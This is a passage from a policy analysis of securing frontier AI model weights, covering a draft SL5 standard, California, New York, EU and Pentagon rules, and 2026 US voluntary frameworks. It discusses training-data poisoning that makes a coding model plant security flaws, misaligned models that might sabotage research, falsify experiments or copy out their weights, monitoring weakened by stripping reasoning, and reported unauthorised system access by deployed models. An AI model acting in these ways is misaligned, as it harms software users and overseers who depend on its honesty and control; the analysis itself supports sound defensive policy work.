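Technical defences do little against someone the company trusts, and RAND's experts thought the strongest states could very likely get a spy hired. The draft therefore sorts every job into five sensitivity levels, from ordinary corporate access to custody of the model weights.

At every level, staff fill in a background form modelled on the one the US government uses for security clearances. The company repeats its checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. From the third level up, staff must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. From the fourth, employees and their referees are also interviewed, and employees must give notice of travel. At the fifth, custodians of the weights also accept restrictions on where they work after they leave.

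Two people must approve each sensitive operation on a covered model, and at least one of them must be a custodian. The company can enforce this by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither half works alone. A foreign intelligence service would then have to recruit or deceive two employees, which is harder and gives the company a second chance to notice.

The two-person rule also applies to the rooms, and this part of the draft may be unworkable as written. Only staff with fifth-level clearance, which is meant for custodians of the weights, may enter a Red Zone without an escort. But every terminal on the sealed network must be in a Red Zone, including those in remote offices. Read literally, this means an ordinary researcher would need either that clearance or a custodian to escort them all day. The company would have to clear so many people that the top level lost its purpose, or let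 very few people do research. A later version could solve this by setting separate rules for the enclaves and the rest of the network.

Private vetting is harder to fix, because a company can check only the records the law lets it see, and a foreign intelligence service can prepare a recruit to pass exactly those checks. Privacy laws in California and Illinois may also limit how closely a company can monitor its staff. The draft standard calls its scheme the strongest feasible private imitation of government clearances, but says it is probably not strong enough.

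The draft standard leaves open how to screen people who are not US citizens to an equivalent level. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, has published an argument against barring foreign researchers from American AI companies. Firms in other industries that handle export-controlled technology have for decades managed foreign employees' access with written plans that specify who may see what. Such a plan can keep a researcher away from the weights, but it cannot show whether a foreign government is putting pressure on the researcher's family.

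### Checking parts and training data

Someone who alters a chip in the factory can bypass every protection the chip is supposed to provide. Under the draft, companies should guard against this by keeping an inventory of suppliers, extending security requirements to subcontractors, buying from more than one source where they can, and inspecting critical parts with X-rays and electrical tests. These measures are expensive and slow, but manufacturers and governments have experience with them. Buying accelerators from several suppliers may be hard, because so few companies make the best ones.

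The draft treats training data as another supply. All data from outside would first enter a staging area, physically separate from the sealed network, where detection software would look for poisoned text, images or code. Anything suspicious would stay there until someone had reviewed it. The company would record which version of the detector cleared each item, so that it could rescan old data when the detector improved.

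Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how to build a detector that a sophisticated attacker cannot fool. Human review adds little protection, because reviewers mainly see what the software has already flagged, and companies may choose to check only a sample of that. Well-made poisoned data would pass the filter and reach the model without anyone having read it.

Banerjee and Aarne describe how this might happen in a scenario set in 2028. Chinese operatives break into an AI company, work out what its data filters let through, and fill public code repositories with poisoned code designed to pass them. The company trains its next coding model on that code, and the model starts to write subtle security flaws into American software, which nobody notices for nine months. The sealed network would make it much harder to learn how the filters work, but it wouldn't keep the poisoned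 code out, because a developer that wants new data has to let some in.

Banerjee and Aarne would therefore add more layers, including testing the finished model for hidden behaviour and monitoring it in use. They consider all of these layers underdeveloped. A more cautious company will delay its research more, because a stricter filter stops more poisoned data but also more harmless data, which people must then review.

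### Who certifies the result, and what about the models?

Under the draft, the company's chief security officer or the site's manager certifies that a facility meets the standard. The government rules that the draft borrows from give that authority to someone outside the contractor. The draft asks whether self-certification would provide meaningful assurance. That is doubtful, because a security officer who refuses to certify a new data centre may leave billions of dollars of equipment idle, and the officer works for the executives waiting to use it.

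Version 0.1 of the draft contains no measures designed for another kind of insider, a misaligned AI model, which is one that pursues aims its developers did not intend. It leaves such measures to future revisions. Thiergart and colleagues accept that a misaligned model might sabotage research or try to copy itself out, and they point out that defences against foreign spies would also help here. For example, a bandwidth limit slows a model that sends out its own weights as much as it slows a human thief.

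This omission is awkward because the standard is meant mainly for companies that automate their research. At such a company, models would write much of the code and run many of the experiments, some without full human review. A human with that much influence would face background checks and regular rescreening, which have no equivalent for a model. A bandwidth limit cannot stop a model from falsifying an experiment or weakening security code it was asked to write.

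Some measures could even make such behaviour harder to spot. To save bandwidth, the authors suggest removing a model's written reasoning before its answer leaves the enclave. People or programs watching for misbehaviour from outside would then lose some of their best evidence. To keep that evidence, the company would have to run the monitoring inside the enclave, which would mean approving more software to run next to the weights.

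### What a company cannot do without the state

With enough money, a company could build most of what the draft describes. But for several of its controls, Thiergart and colleagues identify a stronger government version that private companies cannot normally use.

| Need | What a company can do | What the government could add |
|---|---|---|
| Screen staff | Disclosure forms, lawful private records and interviews | Formal clearances through classified contracts, or shared intelligence |
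| Encrypt links between buildings | Two commercially available devices in series | Devices the NSA certifies for classified traffic |
| Obtain trustworthy chips | Inspections and lists of approved suppliers | Access to the Trusted Foundry programme, normally open only to its contractors |
| Certify buildings | Approval by the company's own officer | Accreditation by an outside official |

The government also knows more about the attackers, including operations that never become public. Banerjee and Aarne want teams from the intelligence agencies to attack AI companies' systems with permission, and private specialists to try to poison the companies' models. These tests would be better evidence of readiness than any certificate.

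Companies are still far from meeting the standard. Faisal cites a Financial Times report of 4 December that security reviews put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to its internal systems. But in its own risk report in August, Anthropic had described sophisticated insiders and states with previously unknown hacking methods as "out of scope" for its safeguards, and said that no frontier developer could stop them. *Closing the AI Security Gap* also puts the leading companies at roughly SL3. None of these judgements comes from a published test, but Anthropic had little to gain by understating its security.

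The case for government help gained force in April 2026, when Anthropic withheld its Mythos Preview model from the public because it was so good at hacking. By late May, according to PYMNTS's *IAPS Recommends Federal Action to Secure Frontier AI Models From Theft*, the model had found more than 10,000 security flaws. That month Rosen and Covino, in *After Mythos*, set out a programme for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank. They recommended that:

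- the White House, the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, speed up technical standards for high-security AI data centres, with more research on confidential computing and tamper-resistant hardware;
- the same agencies and the industry run a small pilot to find out whether advanced protections work for a model in use, and what they cost;
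- the NSA offer AI companies and their data centres the voluntary help with detecting threats that it already gives other industries;
- Congress give CAISI a legal footing and at least $84 million a year.

Rosen and Covino also want the government to accredit outside auditors of AI developers. Of their proposals, this would do the most to address self-certification, if the auditors may test the defences as well as read about them. Rosen and Covino would keep most of the programme voluntary. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the companies could do much more and should be required to.

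Others would give the state a larger role. IFP, another American think tank, published a proposal from the RAND report's team for a national sprint towards SL5. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, argue that Washington must treat the companies' security as its own responsibility. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a gentler start, requiring companies to tell the government how they protect their models. Stricter rules could follow as the models became more dangerous.

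### What it would cost in speed and openness

Government help comes with conditions. An agency that grants clearances can also refuse or withdraw them, so it would have a say in who works on the most capable models. Many leading researchers are foreign citizens, and some would not qualify for clearance or would not want to apply. Staff in a classified programme could publish less and would find it harder to warn the public if they thought their employer was being reckless.

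The draft standard would also make outside testing harder. Rosen and Covino want CAISI to test the models companies keep for internal use, because these are often more capable than the ones they sell. The draft would require outside testers to have an escort at all times and to use company-approved software for any test that reads the weights directly. Regulators who want both secrecy and independent testing will have to pay for cleared testers and secure rooms, and decide who may overrule a company that refuses a test.

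How much speed is worth giving up depends partly on how long the protection would matter. Rosen and Covino estimate that Chinese AI is seven or eight months behind the American frontier, so protecting a single model may preserve a lead of less than a year, while the measures take several years to prepare. The measures make more sense if they protect a long series of models, especially if each one helps to build the next. A thief who took a model capable of automating AI research could use it to close the remaining gap.

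Thiergart and colleagues don't estimate how much money or research time SL5 would require, so a company cannot yet weigh these against the risk of theft. The pilot that Rosen and Covino propose could supply some of these figures. Engineers could run one model behind the draft's protections, measure how much they slow ordinary work, and invite a government team to try to steal the weights.

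## Laws that make security a duty: California, New York, the European Union and US defence contracts

Nobody can fine a company for ignoring the SL5 draft, and until recently no law directly addressed companies that broke their own safety frameworks. California now requires its largest AI developers to publish a security plan and follow it, and New York will do the same from January 2027. The European Union requires adequate protection for the most capable models, regardless of what their developers have promised. Congress has told the US Defense Department to write specific protections into its contracts.

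### California gives a company's own plan legal force

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two states' laws, describes it as the first state law to require standardised safety disclosures from frontier developers. The text archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. Most of the duties apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. A start-up that used investment to train a very capable model could therefore be exempt from most of the duties, even though its weights would be just as valuable to thieves.

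A large developer must publish a framework that describes its approach to ten subjects, including how it protects unreleased model weights from anyone, inside or outside the company, who might alter or transfer them without permission. The requirement sets no minimum level of protection. The developer does not have to say which attackers its defences should stop, or to let anyone test them.

The developer must also follow whatever it publishes. If it doesn't, the state attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue. The same penalty applies to materially false or misleading statements about the framework, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith.

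This gives legal force to the kind of promise companies used to make voluntarily, but it also gives their lawyers a reason to keep the promises vague. A company breaks the law if it commits to two-person approval and forgets to apply it to a backup server, but probably doesn't if it commits only to "appropriate access controls" and never requires a second approval anywhere. A developer can also weaken its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

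Developers may redact their frameworks to protect their cybersecurity or trade secrets. This is sensible, because a detailed public account of a company's defences would help an attacker. But a developer only has to keep the redacted passages for five years, and does not have to send them to a regulator, so possibly nobody outside the company will read the most important passages.

The Act provides for no inspections, and the attorney general will probably depend on employees to report violations. Staff who handle the risk of serious incidents may report a violation to the attorney general or a federal authority, and the company may not punish them for doing so. If an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Other staff keep California's general whistleblower protection. Large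 developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

### New York gave up a stronger rule

New York's legislature first passed a more demanding version of its bill, the RAISE Act. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) describes that version as requiring reasonable safety protocols and cybersecurity protections, and barring the release of models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. Under such a law, the state could have acted against a company with poor security even if the company had never promised better security.

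Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would change it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". In March 2026 she signed amendments that replaced the original with a text close to California's and removed the duty to protect model weights reasonably. Her objection had some force, since a court deciding whether a company had met that duty would have had few agreed standards to apply. Americans for Responsible Innovation would solve this by letting agencies set and enforce formal standards.

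The California and New York laws now define covered companies the same way. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) differs from California's law mainly in its deadlines, penalties and regulator.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| What the plan must describe | How the company "approaches" the security of its weights | "In detail", how the company "handles" it |
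| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the company determines, or has facts to reasonably believe, that one occurred |
| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
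| Whistleblower section | Yes | No |
| First public summary of incidents | From January 2027 | From January 2028 |

The most important difference may be the regulator. New York's Department of Financial Services already sets cybersecurity rules for banks and insurers, so it has experience judging whether a company's protections are adequate. Its new AI office can make rules to implement the Act and may add reporting requirements, such as requiring companies to send it their frameworks. The Act does not clearly let the office require controls such as encryption, and a developer that disliked such a rule would probably challenge it in court.

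Large developers must also file a statement with the office every two years and pay a share of its running costs. A privately held developer must list everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it or did so in the past five years. RAND includes investor vetting in SL4 because an investor may be able to get information or influence that an outsider can't. New York's list would let the state notice an owner with ties to a foreign government, though it involves no vetting.

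### A stolen model may not count as an incident

California and New York both require developers to report "critical safety incidents", but unauthorised access to model weights, or their alteration or exfiltration, counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Most thefts of weights would therefore not qualify. A company might not have to report that a foreign intelligence service had copied its best model, even if it discovered the theft the same day.

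The definition also includes harm from a catastrophic risk, and a loss of control that kills or injures someone. The only kind of incident that requires no actual harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

This is a serious weakness in both laws. A thief who uses a stolen model to attack a hospital might have had it for months, and the hospital may never find out which model the attacker used. An early report would give the government time to warn likely targets or help the company learn how the thief got in. It would also provide some of the missing evidence on whether security standards work. As things stand, California's first public summary could truthfully record no thefts even if several had occurred.

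### The European Union requires adequate protection

The EU's AI Act requires companies that put the most capable general-purpose models on the European market to adequately protect those models and the physical infrastructure they run on. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains how a company can do this. Outside experts, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, chaired the groups that drafted it.

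A company that signs the code starts by setting a Security Goal, which names the attackers its defences should stop. The goal must cover insiders, outsiders who do not work for a state, and any other attackers the company expects, given what its models can do now and will probably be able to do later. OpenAI's own framework has no such goal. Signatories still have some freedom, because the code does not settle whether a goal limited to less skilled insiders would be enough. Anthropic, for example, has described sophisticated insiders as out of scope for its safeguards.

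The company then applies the security measures listed in an appendix to the code. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a template framework based mainly on the code. The template's measures include encrypting weights, limiting internal access to them and guarding against insiders. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, notes that the code also covers physical security. The code also provides for security reviews by independent outsiders. A company may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, and may phase in the measures as its models become more capable.

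Finally, the company reports to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. By the time a model goes on the market, the office should have a report that sets out the Security Goal, every measure taken and how the measures meet the goal. The company must also state how far the measures align with standards or guidance such as RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, and justify any substitutes. It may redact the report only where national security law requires it to. For its most capable models, it must normally send an update at least every six months. The AI Office therefore receives much of the information that a developer in California can withhold.

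The security commitment does not apply to a model that is less capable than one anybody can download. This exemption makes sense for theft but not for tampering, which can still harm the model's customers. The exemption will cover more models as open models improve.

### What it means to sign the code

Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but they must obey the AI Act either way. On 1 August 2025, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, approved the code as an adequate way to show compliance, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*. The Commission offers signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty. Companies that do not sign may show compliance in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*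 (2025). Under the code's own terms, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

Meta refused to sign the code. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said the code's measures "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*. Meta must still protect its covered models adequately, but it cannot rely on the code to persuade the AI Office that it does.

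The duties began to apply in August 2025, but the AI Office only gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced. The Commission kept to this date even though the EU had postponed other parts of the Act, including the rules for high-risk AI systems, to December 2027 or later. The office can request information, get access to models and have them recalled. Article 101 of the Act also allows fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until 2027 to comply, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

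In December 2026 these powers were four months old, too new to judge whether they had made any model harder to steal. The AI Office has opened a secure channel for whistleblowers and has a panel of 60 independent experts to advise it. It will need both, because companies describe their own security in the reports they send to the office.

### The Pentagon can make security a condition of sale

The US government has mostly relied on voluntary arrangements with AI companies, but it can set conditions for those that sell to it. Congress used this power in the National Defense Authorization Act for 2026, the annual defence bill, which became law on 18 December 2025. Three sections cover the security of AI models.

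AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) covers the Defense Department's own systems and gives the department 180 days, until 16 June 2026, to adopt a cybersecurity policy for all the AI it uses. The policy must address threats such as malicious code hidden in a saved model file, tampering, jailbreaks and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read. The section also requires the department to review its existing practices, including its staff's use of unauthorised AI software, and report to the armed services committees by 31 August.

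AI companies have more reason to watch section 1513, which requires the department to write a security framework for the AI it acquires and then change its procurement rules so that contractors must follow it (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, 2025). The framework must cover insider threats, poisoned data, counterfeit parts, tampering and theft. It applies to contractors that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department, and it protects source code, training data and training methods as well as model weights. Protection for the most capable systems should be similar to what the government gives its own national security systems, which is far stricter than anything California requires.

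The framework should build on NIST's catalogue of controls, as the SL5 draft does, and on the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, the department's existing scheme for checking contractors' security. Contractors already know both, which should help them adapt.

But section 1513 sets no deadline for either the framework or the contract rule. It only required the department to update Congress on its progress by 16 June 2026. The section doesn't bind any company until the department changes the procurement rules. Neither section requires the department to publish its policy, its report or its update, so outsiders may not be able to tell whether it met its deadlines.

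Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, notes that the Pentagon's AI strategy puts speed first and sets up a board to remove whatever slows AI down. Kraus still thinks cybersecurity is one area where the Pentagon and Congress agree. They may agree on the general aim, but Section 1513 directs the department to weigh the benefits of security against the drawbacks of slowing AI development, so it could still reject burdensome controls.

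Section 6601 requires the NSA's director to develop guidance on defending AI against theft or sabotage by foreign states and to identify weak points in the AI supply chain, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The NSA's AI Security Center will do this work. Companies don't have to follow the guidance unless the Pentagon copies parts of it into the contracts that section 1513 calls for.

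Section 1513 imposes no duty on a company that does not sell to the Pentagon. A company that sells the Pentagon an older model also has no duty under the section for a more capable model that it keeps for its own research. A company could also decide that the contract is not worth the trouble of complying.

### Two federal proposals would close some of the gaps

On 2 June 2026, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced S. 4656, the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), which went to the Armed Services Committee. Much of the bill concerns weapons and surveillance, but its security provisions would require companies that supply frontier models to the Pentagon to report thefts of model weights within 72 hours, even if no one was hurt. The companies would also have to report credible evidence of an attempted theft, poisoned training data and a model's attempts to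 copy out its weights.

The bill would give contractors seven days to report a serious weakness, such as a failure of access controls that could let someone extract a model, and the Pentagon would then have seven days to tell Congress. The duty would cover models a contractor has developed, apparently including ones it does not sell to the Pentagon. It would therefore cover the more capable model kept for internal research, which section 1513 might not cover.

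The other proposal, also dated 2 June, is broader. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) is a discussion draft backed by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Like California's law, it would require large developers to publish a framework that covers the security of their weights and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. But it would count any unauthorised access to the weights as an incident, even if nobody was injured. Penalties could reach $1 million for each day of a violation.

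The draft would also require large developers to hire outside auditors, licensed by CAISI, to assess them twice a year. The auditors would see unredacted records and have access to staff and systems. They would judge whether the company's protections were adequate as well as whether it followed its own framework. They would have to disclose their funding and show that they were independent of the AI industry, and CAISI could revoke their licence if the models they had approved turned out to be inadequately protected. The draft would also authorise $100 million a year for CAISI, somewhat more than Rosen and Covino had asked for.

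Its test of adequacy is odd, though, because protection is acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. A company could therefore justify weaker security by predicting larger benefits, and companies rarely understate the benefits of their products.

The publication duty would also start only a year after the draft became law, and it would lapse after three years unless Congress renewed it. One section of the draft is headed "Federalization of State laws regulating artificial intelligence model development", which suggests that federal rules would replace at least some state rules. If they replaced California's law and Congress then let the federal duty lapse, companies could have fewer duties than they have now.

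### Promises, outcomes and lists of controls

California and New York require a company to publish a plan and follow it. A regulator can enforce this without knowing much about security, because it only has to compare what the company did with its plan. The requirement also doesn't become outdated, since companies update their own plans. But a company that follows a bad plan still complies.

A law that requires an outcome, such as adequate protection, covers weaknesses that its drafters did not foresee. But it is hard to decide what is adequate. RAND's experts disagreed about what would stop the strongest states, and a company might reasonably object to being fined for missing a standard that nobody had specified beforehand.

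Section 1513 would have the Pentagon list the security controls, so companies would know what to do and inspectors would know what to look for. But such a list tends to become outdated as attackers change their methods, and a company can meet every item on it and still not be secure.

The EU code combines a list of security measures with an outcome to achieve, the Security Goal. Companies can use the list as a default, and the AI Office can object on the basis of the goal if the listed measures are not enough. On paper, this is the best design now in force, because a company cannot excuse weak security by showing that it kept a modest promise or completed a checklist. However, it requires a regulator with enough expertise to challenge a company's account of its own defences.

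### What each regime could do about one careless company

Suppose a company has $2 billion in annual revenue, offices in San Francisco and New York, customers in Europe and a contract to supply its newest model to the Pentagon. It has signed the EU code and promised "appropriate access controls" in its published framework, although any of its 300 researchers can copy the model's weights without a second person's approval and nobody reads the access logs. One researcher copies the weights to a personal drive and sells them to a foreign buyer, but nobody is hurt.

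| Regime | Before the theft | After the company discovers the theft |
|---|---|---|
| California | Could act if the company broke or misrepresented its framework | No report required |
| New York, from January 2027 | The same, and could require more disclosure | No report required |
| EU | Could find the insider controls inadequate and impose a fine | Could use the theft as evidence that protection was inadequate |
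| Section 1513, once the contract rule exists | Could refuse or end the contract if a required control was missing | Could treat the missing control as a breach of contract |
| S. 4656, if enacted | Report due within seven days of discovering a serious access-control failure | Report due within 72 hours |
| Great American AI Act, if enacted | Auditors would assess the controls twice a year | Report due within 15 days |

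California's attorney general would have a weak case. The state could argue that letting 300 people copy the weights is not "appropriate", but the company chose that word because it could mean almost anything. The case would be stronger if an executive had said publicly that the company had robust protection against insiders. Even then, the penalty for a single violation could not exceed $1 million.

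In the EU, the company would have had to include insiders in its Security Goal and explain to the AI Office how its measures would stop them. If it admitted that it lacked the necessary controls, the office could demand a correction, and if it concealed this, an employee could report it through the whistleblower channel. The maximum fine would be about $60 million.

The Pentagon could be the most effective enforcer if it wrote a clear rule, because it could require two-person approval before signing a contract and would not have to prove in court that the company had been careless. At present it has only its general powers over contracts, and the company would not have to follow the NSA's guidance on what to fix.

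Most of the reporting deadlines start only when the company discovers something. This company does not read its logs, so it might never learn of the theft, and then even the 72-hour rule in S. 4656 would produce no report. Of the measures in the table, the twice-yearly audit is the most likely to find the problem in time, since an auditor with access to the systems could ask a researcher to try copying the weights.

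## The voluntary US framework and accord of 2026

The licensed auditors in the House draft do not exist yet, and in the meantime the Trump administration has relied on voluntary arrangements. It invites companies to let the government test their most capable models before release, and six companies have promised to monitor their own models and hire outside auditors. Neither arrangement creates a legal duty, although the administration showed in June 2026 that it could restrict a model by other means.

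### How Mythos changed the policy

President Trump repealed his predecessor's executive order on AI, as he had promised during his campaign. His administration became more interested in oversight after Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release in April 2026 because of the model's hacking ability. Anthropic gave Mythos to trusted partners such as banks and large technology companies, and in early June it added another 150 organisations, as Fortune (2026) reported.

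These partners could find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers had anything as good. But Anthropic chose the partners, and a small hospital or water company it left out had to wait.

In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to share early versions of their models with the government, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. CAISI would lead the evaluations. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) cited a New York Times report that the White House was already considering further steps, including a formal government review of all new models, while some officials wanted early access without the power to block a release. Other officials had publicly compared the planned system to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press, referring to the agency that must approve new drugs before they can be sold in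 the United States.

The officials who wanted access without a veto got what they wanted, at least on paper. Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May but rejected the draft hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, raised concerns. BGR (2026), a Washington lobbying firm, compared that draft with the order he signed on 2 June. The draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model before other partners received it, while the signed order allows 30. Some in the industry had wanted 14. BGR found few other substantive changes. Its managing director Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to the vice president, thought Sacks had perhaps won on the delay but lost the larger dispute.

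### What the order tells agencies to do

The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), dealt first with the government's own defences. It gave officials 30 days, until 2 July, to prioritise the cyber defence of national security, military and civilian federal systems. For military systems it required only "appropriate and expeditious action", a standard that almost any action could meet. It more firmly instructed the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian federal networks, to issue binding directives.

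CISA must also help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI tools for defence, including the most capable models where appropriate. A company choosing its own partners is most likely to overlook these organisations. The order provides no new money for this, but calls for the White House budget office to find out whether existing grants could pay for AI that detects software flaws.

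By the same date, the Treasury had to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws with the NSA and CISA. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can join the clearinghouse voluntarily. Its staff are supposed to coordinate who scans which software, confirm that reported flaws are real, and decide which to fix first.

The number of flaws that Mythos alone had found within weeks shows why a clearinghouse is needed. Suppose five companies use AI to scan the same free program, which three volunteers maintain. The volunteers may spend a week sorting through five reports of one serious flaw and dozens of reports of flaws that don't exist. A clearinghouse could send them one confirmed report, but its list of unrepaired flaws would be a target for intelligence agencies. The order sets no deadlines for repairs, so a large membership would not show that anyone was fixing software faster.

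The order also directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecutions, under existing criminal laws, of people who use AI to break into computers.

### Thirty days with an unreleased model

The rest of the order concerns "covered frontier models", whose hacking abilities pass a threshold that the government sets with a classified test. The NSA director decides which models qualify. A developer can ask for a decision while still working on a model. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and can work with the government to choose those partners.

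The 30 days end when the partners receive the model, so the public may wait much longer. If the partners then had it for six weeks, the public would get it about ten weeks after the government did.

The order states that nothing in this part authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", so an official cannot cite this part as authority to block a release. But that sentence does not limit the government's powers under other laws, and the order's final section says the order creates no rights enforceable against the government in court.

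The administration used one of those other powers ten days later. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced their removal from public access, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. On 26 June OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request. Chief executive Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone that day. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch.

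The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It objects to a system that lets the government take such action in secret, with no published test and no appeal.

### An unpublished framework

The order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework for these reviews. On 3 August the White House said they had met the deadline, but it would not say what the framework contained or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, officials went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. Most of what is publicly known about its contents comes from unnamed people briefed by participants or officials.

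According to the sources cited in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Officials from several agencies would carry out the reviews. They encouraged companies to submit models that were as close as possible to release.

Testing a nearly finished model gives a better idea of what customers will receive, but by then the developer may have used it internally for months. During that time a spy can steal the model, and the model can break into other people's systems, as happened in the breach OpenAI disclosed in July.

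The largest companies had some influence over these terms. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* cites a Politico report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google read a draft and sent joint comments. They wanted to keep comparing versions of a model during development without government interference, and the White House agreed. Agreeing to this may well be reasonable, but smaller developers did not get to comment on the draft.

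### What the review does not test

The NSA's classified test measures a model's hacking ability, not its developer's defences, so a company could take part in the review without fixing its careless security.

The order makes the government's access to models conditional on terms that cover confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. Axios reported that the models would be kept in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who used them. These precautions matter because every extra copy of a model's weights is another target for thieves, and a company's own security measures do not protect a copy on a government computer.

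Axios reported that during the 30 days "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, took this to mean the developer's own staff. If so, the review would restrict internal use, which most rules ignore. The company would also lose up to a month of work with its best model, which is a strong reason not to volunteer. The rule might instead apply to government employees, which would fit the order's language on insider risk. Outsiders cannot tell which reading is right without seeing the text.

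### What six companies promised in September

On 29 September Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for all AI. Microsoft, which had agreed in May to share its models, did not sign.

The accord describes four layers of control, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

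1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use, and makes sure they do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company acts.

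The promise about hacking responds to a run of incidents at the companies that made it. By then Anthropic had reported four cases of its models accessing other organisations' systems without authorisation, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own. The accord is therefore mainly about what a company's models do. None of the four layers, as Mascellino describes them, mentions protecting model weights from theft. A company could include that among its controls, but it might also do everything on the list and still leave its weights easy to steal.

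Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. In October his new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told the companies to report rogue behaviour by their models (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the task force and the six companies agreed on the following (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

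| Deadline | What each company committed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house team that watches over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for its technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt internal standards that set a minimum for these controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to convene independent board members to check that the company is complying |

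A company can meet the December deadlines by appointing people and publishing a plan. The auditor has no deadline for finishing an audit, and the companies promised only to "aim" for the board meeting.

### Who writes the standards

The companies write the standards themselves. Under the accord, the signatories meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. The January commitment is to *internal* standards, so six companies could adopt six different minimums.

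The difference would greatly affect what an auditor could test. Suppose one company's standard says it "monitors agents for unauthorised access", while another's says it records every outgoing connection from a test environment and alerts a named person within five minutes. The auditor could approve the first after reading a policy and seeing a dashboard, but could test the second by making a forbidden connection and timing the alert. The second company could more easily fail its audit, so the accord gives companies a reason to choose the vaguer wording.

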